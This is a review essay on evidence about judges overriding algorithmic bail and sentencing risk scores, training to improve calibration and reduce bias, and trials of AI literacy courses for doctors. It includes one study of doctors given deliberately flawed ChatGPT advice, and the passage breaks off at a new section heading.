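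The policy's effect faded, according to a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, a law professor, described in The Intercept (2020). The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that risk scores also influenced judges in Virginia, though judges often didn't follow the tool's recommendations. The study compared offenders who scored just below the cutoff for diversion with those just above it, who should otherwise be nearly identical. Those below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion got it, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

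Dane County has the cleanest design, a randomised trial that ran from 2017 to 2019. Court staff numbered cases as they arrived, which in effect decided at random whether the judge would see the PSA. The researchers also calculated the recommendation in the cases where the judge didn't see it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published the counts behind these percentages:

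| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Set cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Set cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Set cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Decision matched the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had, a net reduction in disagreements of just under a fifth. Someone who looked only at the cases where the judge saw the PSA could easily mistake 75.5% agreement for heavy reliance. The PSA moved about as many people towards cash bail as away from it, so it made the judge no harsher or more lenient overall.

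*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, concludes that AI tools have had at most a very modest impact and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. "Very modest" describes the impact in Dane County better than in Kentucky in 2011. The low rates at which judges follow the advice make over-reliance less likely but can't rule it out, since they don't show whether the advice that judges followed was right.

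### Why a judge's errors are only partly visible

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 70 and detains 30. Of the 70, 14 commit "misconduct", which here means missing court or getting arrested again. If preventing misconduct is the only aim, releasing those 14 was an error. Detaining anyone who would not have committed misconduct was also an error, but nobody can know how of many of the 30 this was true. The judge therefore made between 14 errors (if all 30 would have committed misconduct) and 44 (if none would have).

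Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The outcome (the "label") exists only for the defendants the judge selected for release. Gathering more cases of the same kind doesn't help, because the outcomes for detained defendants would still be missing.

A randomised trial gets around part of the problem. Suppose another 100 defendants come before the same judge, this time with a risk score in the file. The judge again releases 70, and 10 of them commit misconduct. Taken alone, this group has somewhere between 10 and 40 errors, which overlaps almost entirely with the range of 14 to 44 for the first group. But if chance decided who went into which group, both should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. Call that number G. The judge released 56 such people in the first group and 60 in the second, and wrongly detained the rest:

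$$\text{errors without the score} = 14 + (G - 56) = G - 42$$

$$\text{errors with the score} = 10 + (G - 60) = G - 50$$

The score prevented eight errors whatever G is. The trial can show whether the score reduced the judge's errors, even though it can't show how many the judge made.

Ben-Michael and colleagues use this reasoning in Dane County. They have to assume that the PSA affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which would be false if a judge told a defendant about the score and the defendant behaved differently as a result. A judge who sees scores in half of all cases might also learn from them and decide the other half differently, which would make the tool's effect look too small. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how the design of such a trial can change the measured effect.

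In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) asked whether each judge in a mid-Atlantic city did better than the algorithm would have done while releasing the same number of people. They had no randomised trial of the tool. If a judge released 70 defendants and there were 14 cases of misconduct, that 20% rate has to be compared with the rate for the 70 defendants with the lowest risk scores. Some of those 70 were jailed, so we can't observe whether they would have committed misconduct if released.

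The solution relies on the court's almost random assignment of judges to cases, which meant that every judge saw similar defendants. Suppose one judge releases 80% of the people with these low scores, and 14% of those released commit misconduct. A more lenient judge releases 90%, and 15% of those released commit misconduct. If the trend continues, the rate would be 16% for a judge who released all of them. The algorithm's estimated rate is therefore 16%, compared with the judge's 20%.

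This assumes that the trend continues up to full release, which is a safer assumption when many judges already release nearly everyone. It also assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. Using the random assignment makes the estimate much more precise. When Angelova and colleagues did not use it and considered only the best and worst cases for detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

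The other two studies avoid the problem because they address narrower questions. Stevenson and Doleac compared reoffending among people eligible for Virginia's tool with reoffending among people who weren't, before and after its introduction. If reoffending in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, this comparison can show whether the tool reduced crime overall, but not which sentences were mistakes. They did not attempt it for sex offenders, most of whom were still in prison when the data ended. Albright assumed that nothing else in June 2011 affected lower-risk cases differently from high-risk ones. She measured only judges' decisions, so her results can't show whether the extra leniency was wise.

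### Do overrides improve on the algorithm?

Angelova and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, from 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a report that contained the scores, the recommendation and other details such as the exact charges and whether the defendant was homeless. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

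On average, these overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points compared with letting the algorithm choose the same number of people to release. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. Angelova and colleagues report the same main result in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. They had about as many years on the bench as their colleagues and similar political affiliations, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford, while the less successful judges put far more weight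 on demographic factors such as race.

The less successful judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case in front of them. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants in other cases. Misconduct among the people they released didn't detectably change.

One weakness is that Angelova and colleagues count a defendant as detained if the judge set money bail and the defendant couldn't pay it. In some "overrides", the judge may therefore have expected the defendant to go home. The judge would still have been wrong, but about whether the defendant could afford bail. That would fit the finding that the better judges took money into account.

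The Dane County results seem to point the other way. Seeing the PSA did not reduce the judge's errors, and following every PSA recommendation would have produced more errors than the judge made, both in predicting missed court dates and in predicting violent crime. (Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried a large language model in the judge's place, and that did worse too.)

However, the two studies tested the algorithm differently. Angelova and colleagues had it release exactly as many people as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as the court issued them, which were stricter than the judge's decisions. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%. Many of the PSA's extra errors were recommendations of cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble without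 it. An algorithm can rank defendants better than a judge and still give worse advice because its cutoff is in the wrong place. A judge who noticed that the cutoff was too strict could improve on the advice by being more lenient across the board, even without being able to tell which recommendations were wrong.

### Are overrides mistakes?

An override can be an error or a response to something the tool leaves out. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives the usual argument for letting judges override, which is that the data may contain mistakes or a case may have unusual features that make the algorithm unreliable. Evidence from the most successful judges in the mid-Atlantic city suggests that this happens, though not often.

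Judges may also have goals other than minimizing reoffending. In Virginia, they were often lenient with young defendants despite their high risk scores. The tool's introduction raised young people's chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance would have raised it by 15 points. Courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac think that earlier research mistook some of this leniency for bad prediction. In the final version of their study (2024), they conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

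That is a reasonable interpretation, but judges could also be lenient towards young defendants because they mispredict risk. *Prediction Errors, Incarceration, and Violent Crime* reports a survey in which prosecutors underestimated how steeply the rate of rearrest for violence falls with age. A judge who made the same error would underestimate the difference in risk between a 20-year-old and a 40-year-old, and might be lenient with the younger one by mistake. Leniency towards the young therefore doesn't prove that judges are acting on principle, though a survey of prosecutors can't show that Virginia's judges made this error.

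Judges' values are a weaker defence of their decisions at bail hearings in the mid-Atlantic city, where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges might still care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, but Angelova and colleagues got similar results whichever kind of misconduct they counted.

Racial bias in how judges respond to the advice is harder to rule out. In slides on the Kentucky study, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial gaps statewide, but gaps widened in the courts where it had the most influence. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with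 the same score. Judges have information that the tool doesn't use, so defendants with the same score may differ in relevant ways. But if that information justified the harsher treatment, Black defendants should commit more misconduct after release than white defendants with the same score.

Fear of blame also affects how judges respond. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a judge gets more blame for releasing someone who reoffends than for detaining someone who wouldn't have. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but they soon returned to their old habits. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. These judges evidently knew how to follow the algorithm and did so when it served their interests.

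Each explanation predicts something different:

| Why the judge overrides | What researchers should see |
|---|---|
| Useful extra information | Less misconduct than under the algorithm, at the same release rate |
| Poor prediction | Judge's own risk estimates don't match what released defendants do |
| Different values | Judge's risk estimate agrees with the score, but the decision doesn't |
| Fear of blame | Overrides rise or fall with publicity, while the information stays the same |

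Two of these tests require knowing how risky the judge thought the defendant was, which court records don't show. A court could collect this by asking judges to estimate the risk as a percentage before each decision. If a judge and the tool both put a 19-year-old's risk at 40% and she releases him anyway, she has made a value judgment, and a later arrest would not prove that she misjudged the risk.

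### What judges would need to learn

The field studies offer little support for training judges to be more suspicious of algorithms. Judges already override algorithmic advice freely, and in both Kentucky and Virginia the advice lost influence over time without anyone teaching judges to be sceptical.

The case for training judges to accept more advice is stronger in the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges would have done better by following the algorithm's ranking. But the same training would have led to worse decisions by the judges who improved on that ranking. In Dane County, it would have meant more cash bail for people who didn't need it. How much advice judges should accept depends on where the local cutoff lies and how good each judge is.

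Training could instead help judges make better choices about when to override the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to concentrate on relevant facts that the algorithm omits, such as what a defendant can afford when the judge sets bail. None of these studies tested such training. The mid-Atlantic judges had all been trained on how the scoring system worked, and most still overrode it no better than chance. The training may have helped somewhat, since there was no untrained group for comparison, but knowing how the score was calculated was clearly not enough for those judges to recognize when it was misleading.

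A court would also struggle to decide which judges to train. Even with hundreds of cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges did worse than the algorithm but generally couldn't reliably identify which ones did. And training in prediction wouldn't prevent overrides that come from a judge's values or from fear of bad publicity.

These results concern simple scores that add up a few facts, and nearly all come from American courts. Judges can see every fact that goes into such a score and recalculate it by hand. They may well respond differently to a draft ruling from a language model, which comes with no such list of facts to check.

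## Can judgement be trained at all?

Psychologists tried to improve professional judgment long before AI advice existed, and courses on AI borrow their methods, such as warnings about common errors, practice cases and feedback. In some of this older research, an hour or less of training made people somewhat more accurate for months. But how much people can learn depends on the task, and some of the predictions judges must make are very hard to learn from.

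### Where experience builds skill

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied experts such as fire commanders whose intuition served them well. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert but mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) sets two conditions for that trust. The environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable cues to what will happen, and people need long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those cues.

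Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers interviewed them about specific cases and found a set of cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. They wrote a course to teach the cues to new nurses. Kahneman and Klein report that the course spread widely, but they don't report how many infections its graduates detected.

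Weather forecasters also get quick feedback, since a forecast of rain for tomorrow can be checked by tomorrow night. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) points out that they are well calibrated about rain, less so about hail, and overconfident on general knowledge questions. The feedback seems to have improved their judgement about rain without improving their calibration in general.

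The evidence on doctors' judgement is mixed. Kahneman and Klein consider medicine a fairly regular environment, but a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau lists physicians both among professionals with real expertise and among those who perform poorly. The same doctor can be expert at one diagnosis and not at another. Feedback can also mislead. One early 20th-century physician often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. His predictions were usually right because he was spreading the infection himself by not washing his hands between patients.

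Shanteau listed court judges among the poor performers, along with stockbrokers and clinical psychologists. He listed livestock judges among the good ones. Kahneman and Klein don't analyse courts further, but bail decisions appear to fail both of their conditions. The cues are weak. Morewedge and colleagues note that very simple mathematical models beat highly trained professionals at the similar task of deciding on parole. The feedback is slow and covers only the people a judge released, so she could easily learn to detain more people without getting any better at predicting which ones are dangerous.

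Judges get more feedback on other parts of the job. When a judge misreads a statute, an appeal court may say so and explain why. A judge can therefore be an expert in law but a poor forecaster, and may not notice where the expertise ends, because confidence is a poor indicator of accuracy. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

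### What calibration training teaches

When cues are weak, nobody can predict very accurately, but people can still learn how confident to be in their predictions. In calibration training, they answer many questions, estimate the probability that each answer is right, and then see how often they were right at each level of confidence.

The Brier score is the usual way to grade such probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, with f as the forecast probability and x as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't,

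$$\text{Brier score} = (f - x)^2 + [(1 - f) - (1 - x)]^2$$

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2. (Some researchers use only the first term, which halves every score.) If a judge says a defendant is 90% likely to return to court and he does, she scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If he doesn't, she scores 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. A forecast of 50% scores 0.50 either way.

Suppose three judges each make forecasts for the same 20 released defendants, 14 of whom return to court.

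| | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90% for everyone | 0.50 |
| Judge B | 70% for everyone | 0.42 |
| Judge C | 90% for ten people, of whom 9 return, and 50% for the other ten, of whom 5 return | 0.34 |

Three hypothetical judges estimate the chance that each defendant will return to court. Judge A is so overconfident that she does no better than someone who always says 50%. Judge B is perfectly calibrated but can't tell defendants apart. Judge C is calibrated and can partly tell who will return, an ability that forecasters call resolution. A course could turn Judge A into Judge B just by teaching her to say 70% when she feels 90% sure, but to turn her into Judge C it would also have to teach her something about defendants.

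The classic experiments mostly achieved the first kind of improvement. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after every session. Participants learned a lot, but nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had the same result. The two experiments trained only 24 people. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

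Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspect that people who improved so fast had learned only to adjust the size of the numbers they reported. They add that miscalibration might also come from how people use information, and adjusting the numbers wouldn't fix that.

Even that simple adjustment could help someone who receives advice. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and a doctor is right 70% of the time but believes she is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, she will think the AI is right in 31% of their disagreements, when it is right in 63%. She will keep her own answer when she should usually change it. Better calibration would correct that general policy, but it wouldn't help her tell which of the AI's answers are wrong.

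In Sieck and Arkes (2005), participants predicted from five facts whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide, and could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time. They seldom looked at it, were less accurate than it was, and were highly overconfident. In two experiments, neither telling them the outcomes nor giving them calibration feedback reduced their overconfidence. In a third, a stronger form of calibration feedback reduced it, and participants then relied on the equation more and judged better. Since the equation was more accurate than they were, the gain may have come entirely from accepting its answers more readily.

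The form of the feedback evidently matters. Benson and Önkal, in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (1992), had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and compared simple outcome feedback with three kinds of feedback on performance. Feedback on calibration improved calibration. Differences in the tasks, and probably in the detail of the feedback, may explain why Sieck and Arkes report failures instead.

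A more recent study suggests that generic training can carry over to specific forecasts. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* describes 153 business students who made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the generic training, which took less than half an hour, modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores. However, the study was exploratory, and its analysis relied on matching similar students.

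Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, think that efforts to train calibration may be misplaced. They argue that someone who learns the outcome of each event before forecasting the next should expect to be well calibrated, but that someone who gets no such feedback should expect this only if the events are independent. Suppose a judge thinks that either 20% or 40% of defendants will reoffend this year, depending on the local economy, and finds the two rates equally likely. She can sensibly give each defendant a 30% risk, even though she knows the actual rate will be 20% or 40%. A poor calibration score for that year wouldn't show that she had reasoned badly. However, Kadane and Lichtenstein don't dismiss the many findings of overconfidence, and the economy couldn't easily explain a bias that appears year after year.

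### Forty-five minutes of training in a forecasting tournament

The strongest evidence that training can improve accuracy on real events comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years. More than 2,000 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to about 45 minutes of training in probability.

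The training taught people to start from a reference class, a set of similar past events. When asked whether a clash in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian within four months, the best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the share of past four-month periods with such a clash. The training also taught people to average estimates from polls, models and expert panels, and to watch for overconfidence and the habit of seeking only evidence that supports a first guess.

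Trained forecasters who worked alone had lower (better) Brier scores at every stage of a question's life:

| Average Brier score | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 2, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The early gain of 0.04 is half the difference between Judge A and Judge B. It is small, but the course took only 45 minutes and the benefit lasted through tournament years of eight to ten months, though forecasters could reopen the training material at any time. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that over four years of the project, training of under an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with no training.

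Training improved both calibration and resolution, and the statistical evidence is stronger for resolution. The trained forecasters therefore became better at separating events that would happen from events that wouldn't, rather than only making their estimates less extreme. This is probably because the course taught them how to reach an estimate as well as warning them about overconfidence. Working in a team helped even more than training. In the middle weeks of Year 2, untrained forecasters in teams scored 0.32, better than trained forecasters working alone.

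Forecasters who use good methods can still do badly on a single question. In December 2011 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, so the answer to the question about sea clashes was yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on it, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Without their 199 questions with known answers, Mellers and colleagues could not have seen that training worked. The forecasters also saw their own Brier scores during the tournament, something few professionals get to see.

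### A game against bias

Debiasing training targets particular errors in reasoning, whereas forecasting training teaches people how to estimate. Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to play a detective game for about an hour or watch a 30-minute video. Both covered the same three biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. A second experiment, with a new game and video, covered three others, including anchoring, which is giving too much weight to the first number one sees. The main difference between the games and the videos was that the games gave players practice and personal feedback on their mistakes.

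| Reduction in bias score | Immediately | 8 weeks later (first experiment) or 12 weeks later (second) |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% |

These are large effects for a single session, but everyone got either the game or the video, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. The comparison between game and video doesn't have this problem. People who watched the video were better immediately afterwards at recognising and naming the biases, but people who played the game were less biased in their own answers, so someone who can explain a bias in an exam may still commit it.

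The first game taught players about three forms of confirmation bias, and the researchers tested them on those and on three others. Players improved on both sets, and after eight weeks they did about as well on the untaught forms as on the taught ones. But the researchers measured this improvement with test questions, which may have reminded players of the game.

In *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) removed the reminder. Business students in Paris played the detective game in a computer laboratory and, in a separate course, solved a case about whether a racing team should enter a race. Nobody told them the two were connected. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and students who compared two graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in cold weather.

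Of the 182 students who had already played the training game, 58.8% made the wrong choice, which was to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who hadn't played. That is a relative reduction of 19%, which matches the journal abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, although the figure in the accepted manuscript is 29%. The effect didn't detectably fade among students who had played six or seven weeks earlier.

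The students picked their own sessions, so they weren't randomly assigned to play the game before or after the case. The trained group also scored higher on a test of reflective thinking, perhaps because of the game or because more careful students signed up early. The effect remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for those scores and for grades. Among the 50 students who played within a day of the case, before or after, the gap was wider (50.0% against 85.7%).

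A harder problem is that withdrawing was the only right answer in the case. A course that made students generally reluctant to take risks would have produced the same result. Sellier and colleagues tried to rule this out by showing that students' confidence in their decisions didn't explain the effect, but people can be very confident in a cautious decision. To rule it out, they would have needed a second case in which racing was correct. The written answers don't settle the question either, because trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did, but not significantly more arguments against it.

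### Courses for judges

None of these experiments was designed to train judges, who are open to the same errors. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), gave 167 US federal magistrate judges short written cases. In one, some of the judges first had to rule on a meritless motion claiming that a badly injured man's case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Those judges awarded him 29% less on average than judges who hadn't seen the motion. This effect is anchoring, one of the biases in the second game, but the Pittsburgh experiment didn't test whether playing the game would change an award of damages.

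Judges also have gaps in their knowledge of science. Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the Gatekeepers*, surveyed 400 American state trial judges about the Supreme Court's criteria for admitting scientific evidence. Only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and only 4% clearly understood error rates. A judge who doesn't know what an error rate is will struggle to interpret a vendor's statement of how often its risk score is wrong. Teaching seems more likely to fill this kind of gap than to make up for a lack of feedback, though a survey can't show that better-informed judges would admit better evidence.

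One course for judges did have large measurable effects. From the 1970s, almost half of US federal judges attended a two-week economics programme. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2022) found that after the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed longer prison sentences. Judges chose whether to attend, so the comparison is valid only if, without the course, attendees' decisions would have followed the same trend as other judges'.

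If that assumption is right, two weeks of teaching can change how experienced judges decide real cases. But Ash, Chen and Naidu had no independent standard for the right sentence, so their results can't show whether the decisions got better. A course that taught judges bad economics could have changed their rulings just as much. The forecasting tournament measured accuracy against known outcomes, but it didn't involve judges.

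To test whether a course improves judges' predictions, a court could ask them before each bail decision how likely the defendant is to break the terms of bail if released, then compare their Brier scores before and after the course. But it could score only the predictions about defendants who were released. If the course made judges stricter, they would release fewer risky people, the remaining cases would be easier to predict, and their scores would improve even if they had learned nothing. The court could avoid this by giving trained and untrained judges the same old case files from released defendants whose outcomes are known. That test would still leave out the kind of defendant whom judges almost always detain.

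## Does teaching professionals about AI improve how they use its advice?

AI literacy training is general teaching about how AI systems work, where they fail and how to check them. It differs from calibration and debiasing courses, which teach people about their own reasoning. There is little evidence that it helps, particularly for professionals. In two trials on doctors in Pakistan, every participant had taken a course, so the results can't show what effect the course had. Trials that compared people with and without this training mostly used school students or lay volunteers. The training often changed how readily they accepted AI advice, increasing acceptance in some trials and reducing it in others. Fewer trials found signs that it helped them tell good advice from bad.

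### What a course contains

*Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* (2026), a plan for an experiment on programmers, follows Long and Magerko in defining AI literacy as the competencies that let people evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool. Courses meant to teach these competencies range from a four-minute text to 20 hours of classes.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes one example of such teaching, a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged about 13 to 15. Instructors first explained how a language model generates text and why a fluent answer can be incomplete or false. The class then discussed common problems in such answers. In small groups, pupils received a goal and a ready-made prompt (the instruction a user types), predicted whether it would produce a good answer, tried it and judged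 the result. If the answer was not good enough, they rewrote the prompt or asked a further question.

AI literacy could help people tell good advice from bad if it shows them why an error happened. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, a research plan, gives the example of a programmer whose coding assistant hasn't seen her data file, so it guesses the column names and the code fails. If she knows what the assistant can and can't see, she will check column names in future and go on using its other suggestions. Otherwise, she may decide that the assistant is no good and reject its next answer, which could be right. The plan's hypothesis is that AI-literate people will take less bad advice and recover faster afterwards.

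Much of what courses teach is fairly general. A doctor who learns that language models sometimes make things up knows that a few of the answers they get may be false, but not which ones.

### Two trials in which every doctor had taken the course

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, and his colleagues ran both Pakistani trials. Their 20-hour course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

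The first trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, enrolled 60 licensed doctors, of whom 58 finished. It randomly assigned them to use conventional resources either alone or with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The doctors had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. Experts graded the diagnoses each doctor considered, the evidence given for and against each diagnosis, and the next steps proposed. Doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points. Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case.

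The groups differed only in access to GPT-4o, so the 27.5-point difference measures how much GPT-4o helped trained doctors. Untrained doctors might have gained as much. Qazi and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the result underscores a critical need for AI education.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that doctors may benefit more from a language model when they also get AI literacy training. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 American physicians without giving them such training, and access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their scores. The two studies tested different tools, so comparing them may not show whether training helps.

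| Average or typical score | Without the language model | With it |
|---|---|---|
| American physicians, no course | 74% | 76% |
| Pakistani physicians, 20-hour course | 43% | 71% |

The Pakistani doctors gained far more than the Americans, but that is no good reason to credit the course. They started with much lower scores, so they had more room to improve with or without a course, and they didn't end up scoring higher than the Americans. The trials also used different models and may have used different cases and marking standards.

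The first trial also suggests that doctors who took the course still fell some way short of making the best use of the AI. GPT-4o alone scored about 83%, which was 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. The doctors did better than the AI in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the authors' university. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seemed to have missed. Since the AI scored higher overall, the doctors must have lost more points in the other cases than they gained in these.

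The second trial tested what happens when the advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave six cases to 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course. The doctors could choose to read ChatGPT's recommendation for each case. For 22 doctors, the recommendations were free of errors. For the other 22, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

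| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Right diagnosis named first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the second group's cases contained no errors. If the two groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the second group named the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the altered ones, compared with about 90% for the first group. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read a wrong recommendation was probably even larger.

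The trial by Qazi and colleagues is good evidence that 20 hours of training doesn't fully protect doctors from an AI's errors. It can't show whether the training gave them any protection, because no untrained doctors took part. The trained doctors scored 85% with error-free advice and 73% with planted errors, which is compatible with the training having helped, made no difference or done harm. If untrained doctors would have scored 85% and 60%, the training cut the damage from the errors by more than half without making doctors worse at using good advice. If they would have scored 85% and 73%, it made no difference. If they would have scored 92% and 73%, it made doctors worse at using good advice without helping them catch bad advice.

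Their trial of on-screen cues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, likewise recruited only AI-trained physicians. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, an American pilot study of 185 medical students, also had no untrained group for comparison, since all the students had attended a lecture on AI. After consulting an AI, 65 students became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported being more influenced by the AI than the remaining students did, and the study concludes that students didn't reliably tell helpful influence from harmful. This result is unsurprising, since someone who adopts a wrong diagnosis on the AI's advice presumably thinks it is right, and it is little evidence of whether the lecture helped.

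### Would wrong information from any source have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the second trial may show the effect of wrong information from any source. The doctors might have done just as badly if a senior colleague or a textbook had suggested the same wrong diagnoses, and in that case "automation bias" would be the wrong name for the problem.

The trial by Qazi and colleagues measured only a drop in doctors' scores, so it can't show whether they accepted flawed advice because it came from an AI. Doctors who checked the advice carefully but still found it convincing would also have lowered the average. To separate these explanations, the trial would have needed a third group that received the same errors from a human source.

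Other research makes the objection plausible. For example, the meritless motion that lowered American magistrate judges' awards involved no computer. Language models may be worse than other sources, because fluent, assured wording can suggest more confidence than an answer deserves. But in a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez found no study that had tested this directly.

The trial also had no group of doctors who worked without AI advice, so the 14-point difference could have two sources. Some doctors may have abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. Others may have been wrong anyway and only missed the help that the first group got. On the same assumption as before, the second group's reasoning score on the altered cases was about 62%, well above the 43% that doctors scored without AI in the first trial. Differences in the cases may explain that gap, so it doesn't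 show that flawed advice was better than none, but it does show that the size of the "harm" depends heavily on the comparison used.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to answer questions with correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The questions were 25 multiple-choice cases in the style of the American medical licensing exam, according to an editorial by Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*. Students given misleading explanations did significantly worse than students given none, while correct explanations brought no significant gain. Students given misleading explanations also tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong, and a student who is confident in a wrong answer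 has little reason to ask a supervisor for help.

Teng and colleagues call for more teaching of critical appraisal. Their trial varied the advice but did not test any teaching, so it provides better evidence that the problem exists than that teaching would fix it. It also had no group that received the same false explanations from a person.

Whether a doctor would have believed the same error from a colleague matters to someone designing a course, though not to the patient. If doctors accept wrong advice because they lack the knowledge to refute it, lessons on how language models work will do little, and more medical teaching might help more. Researchers could test this by giving the same wrong advice to doctors who have and haven't taken a course on AI, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a colleague. If the course works by teaching people about AI, it should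 help more when the advice is labelled as the AI's.

### Trials that compared taught and untaught people

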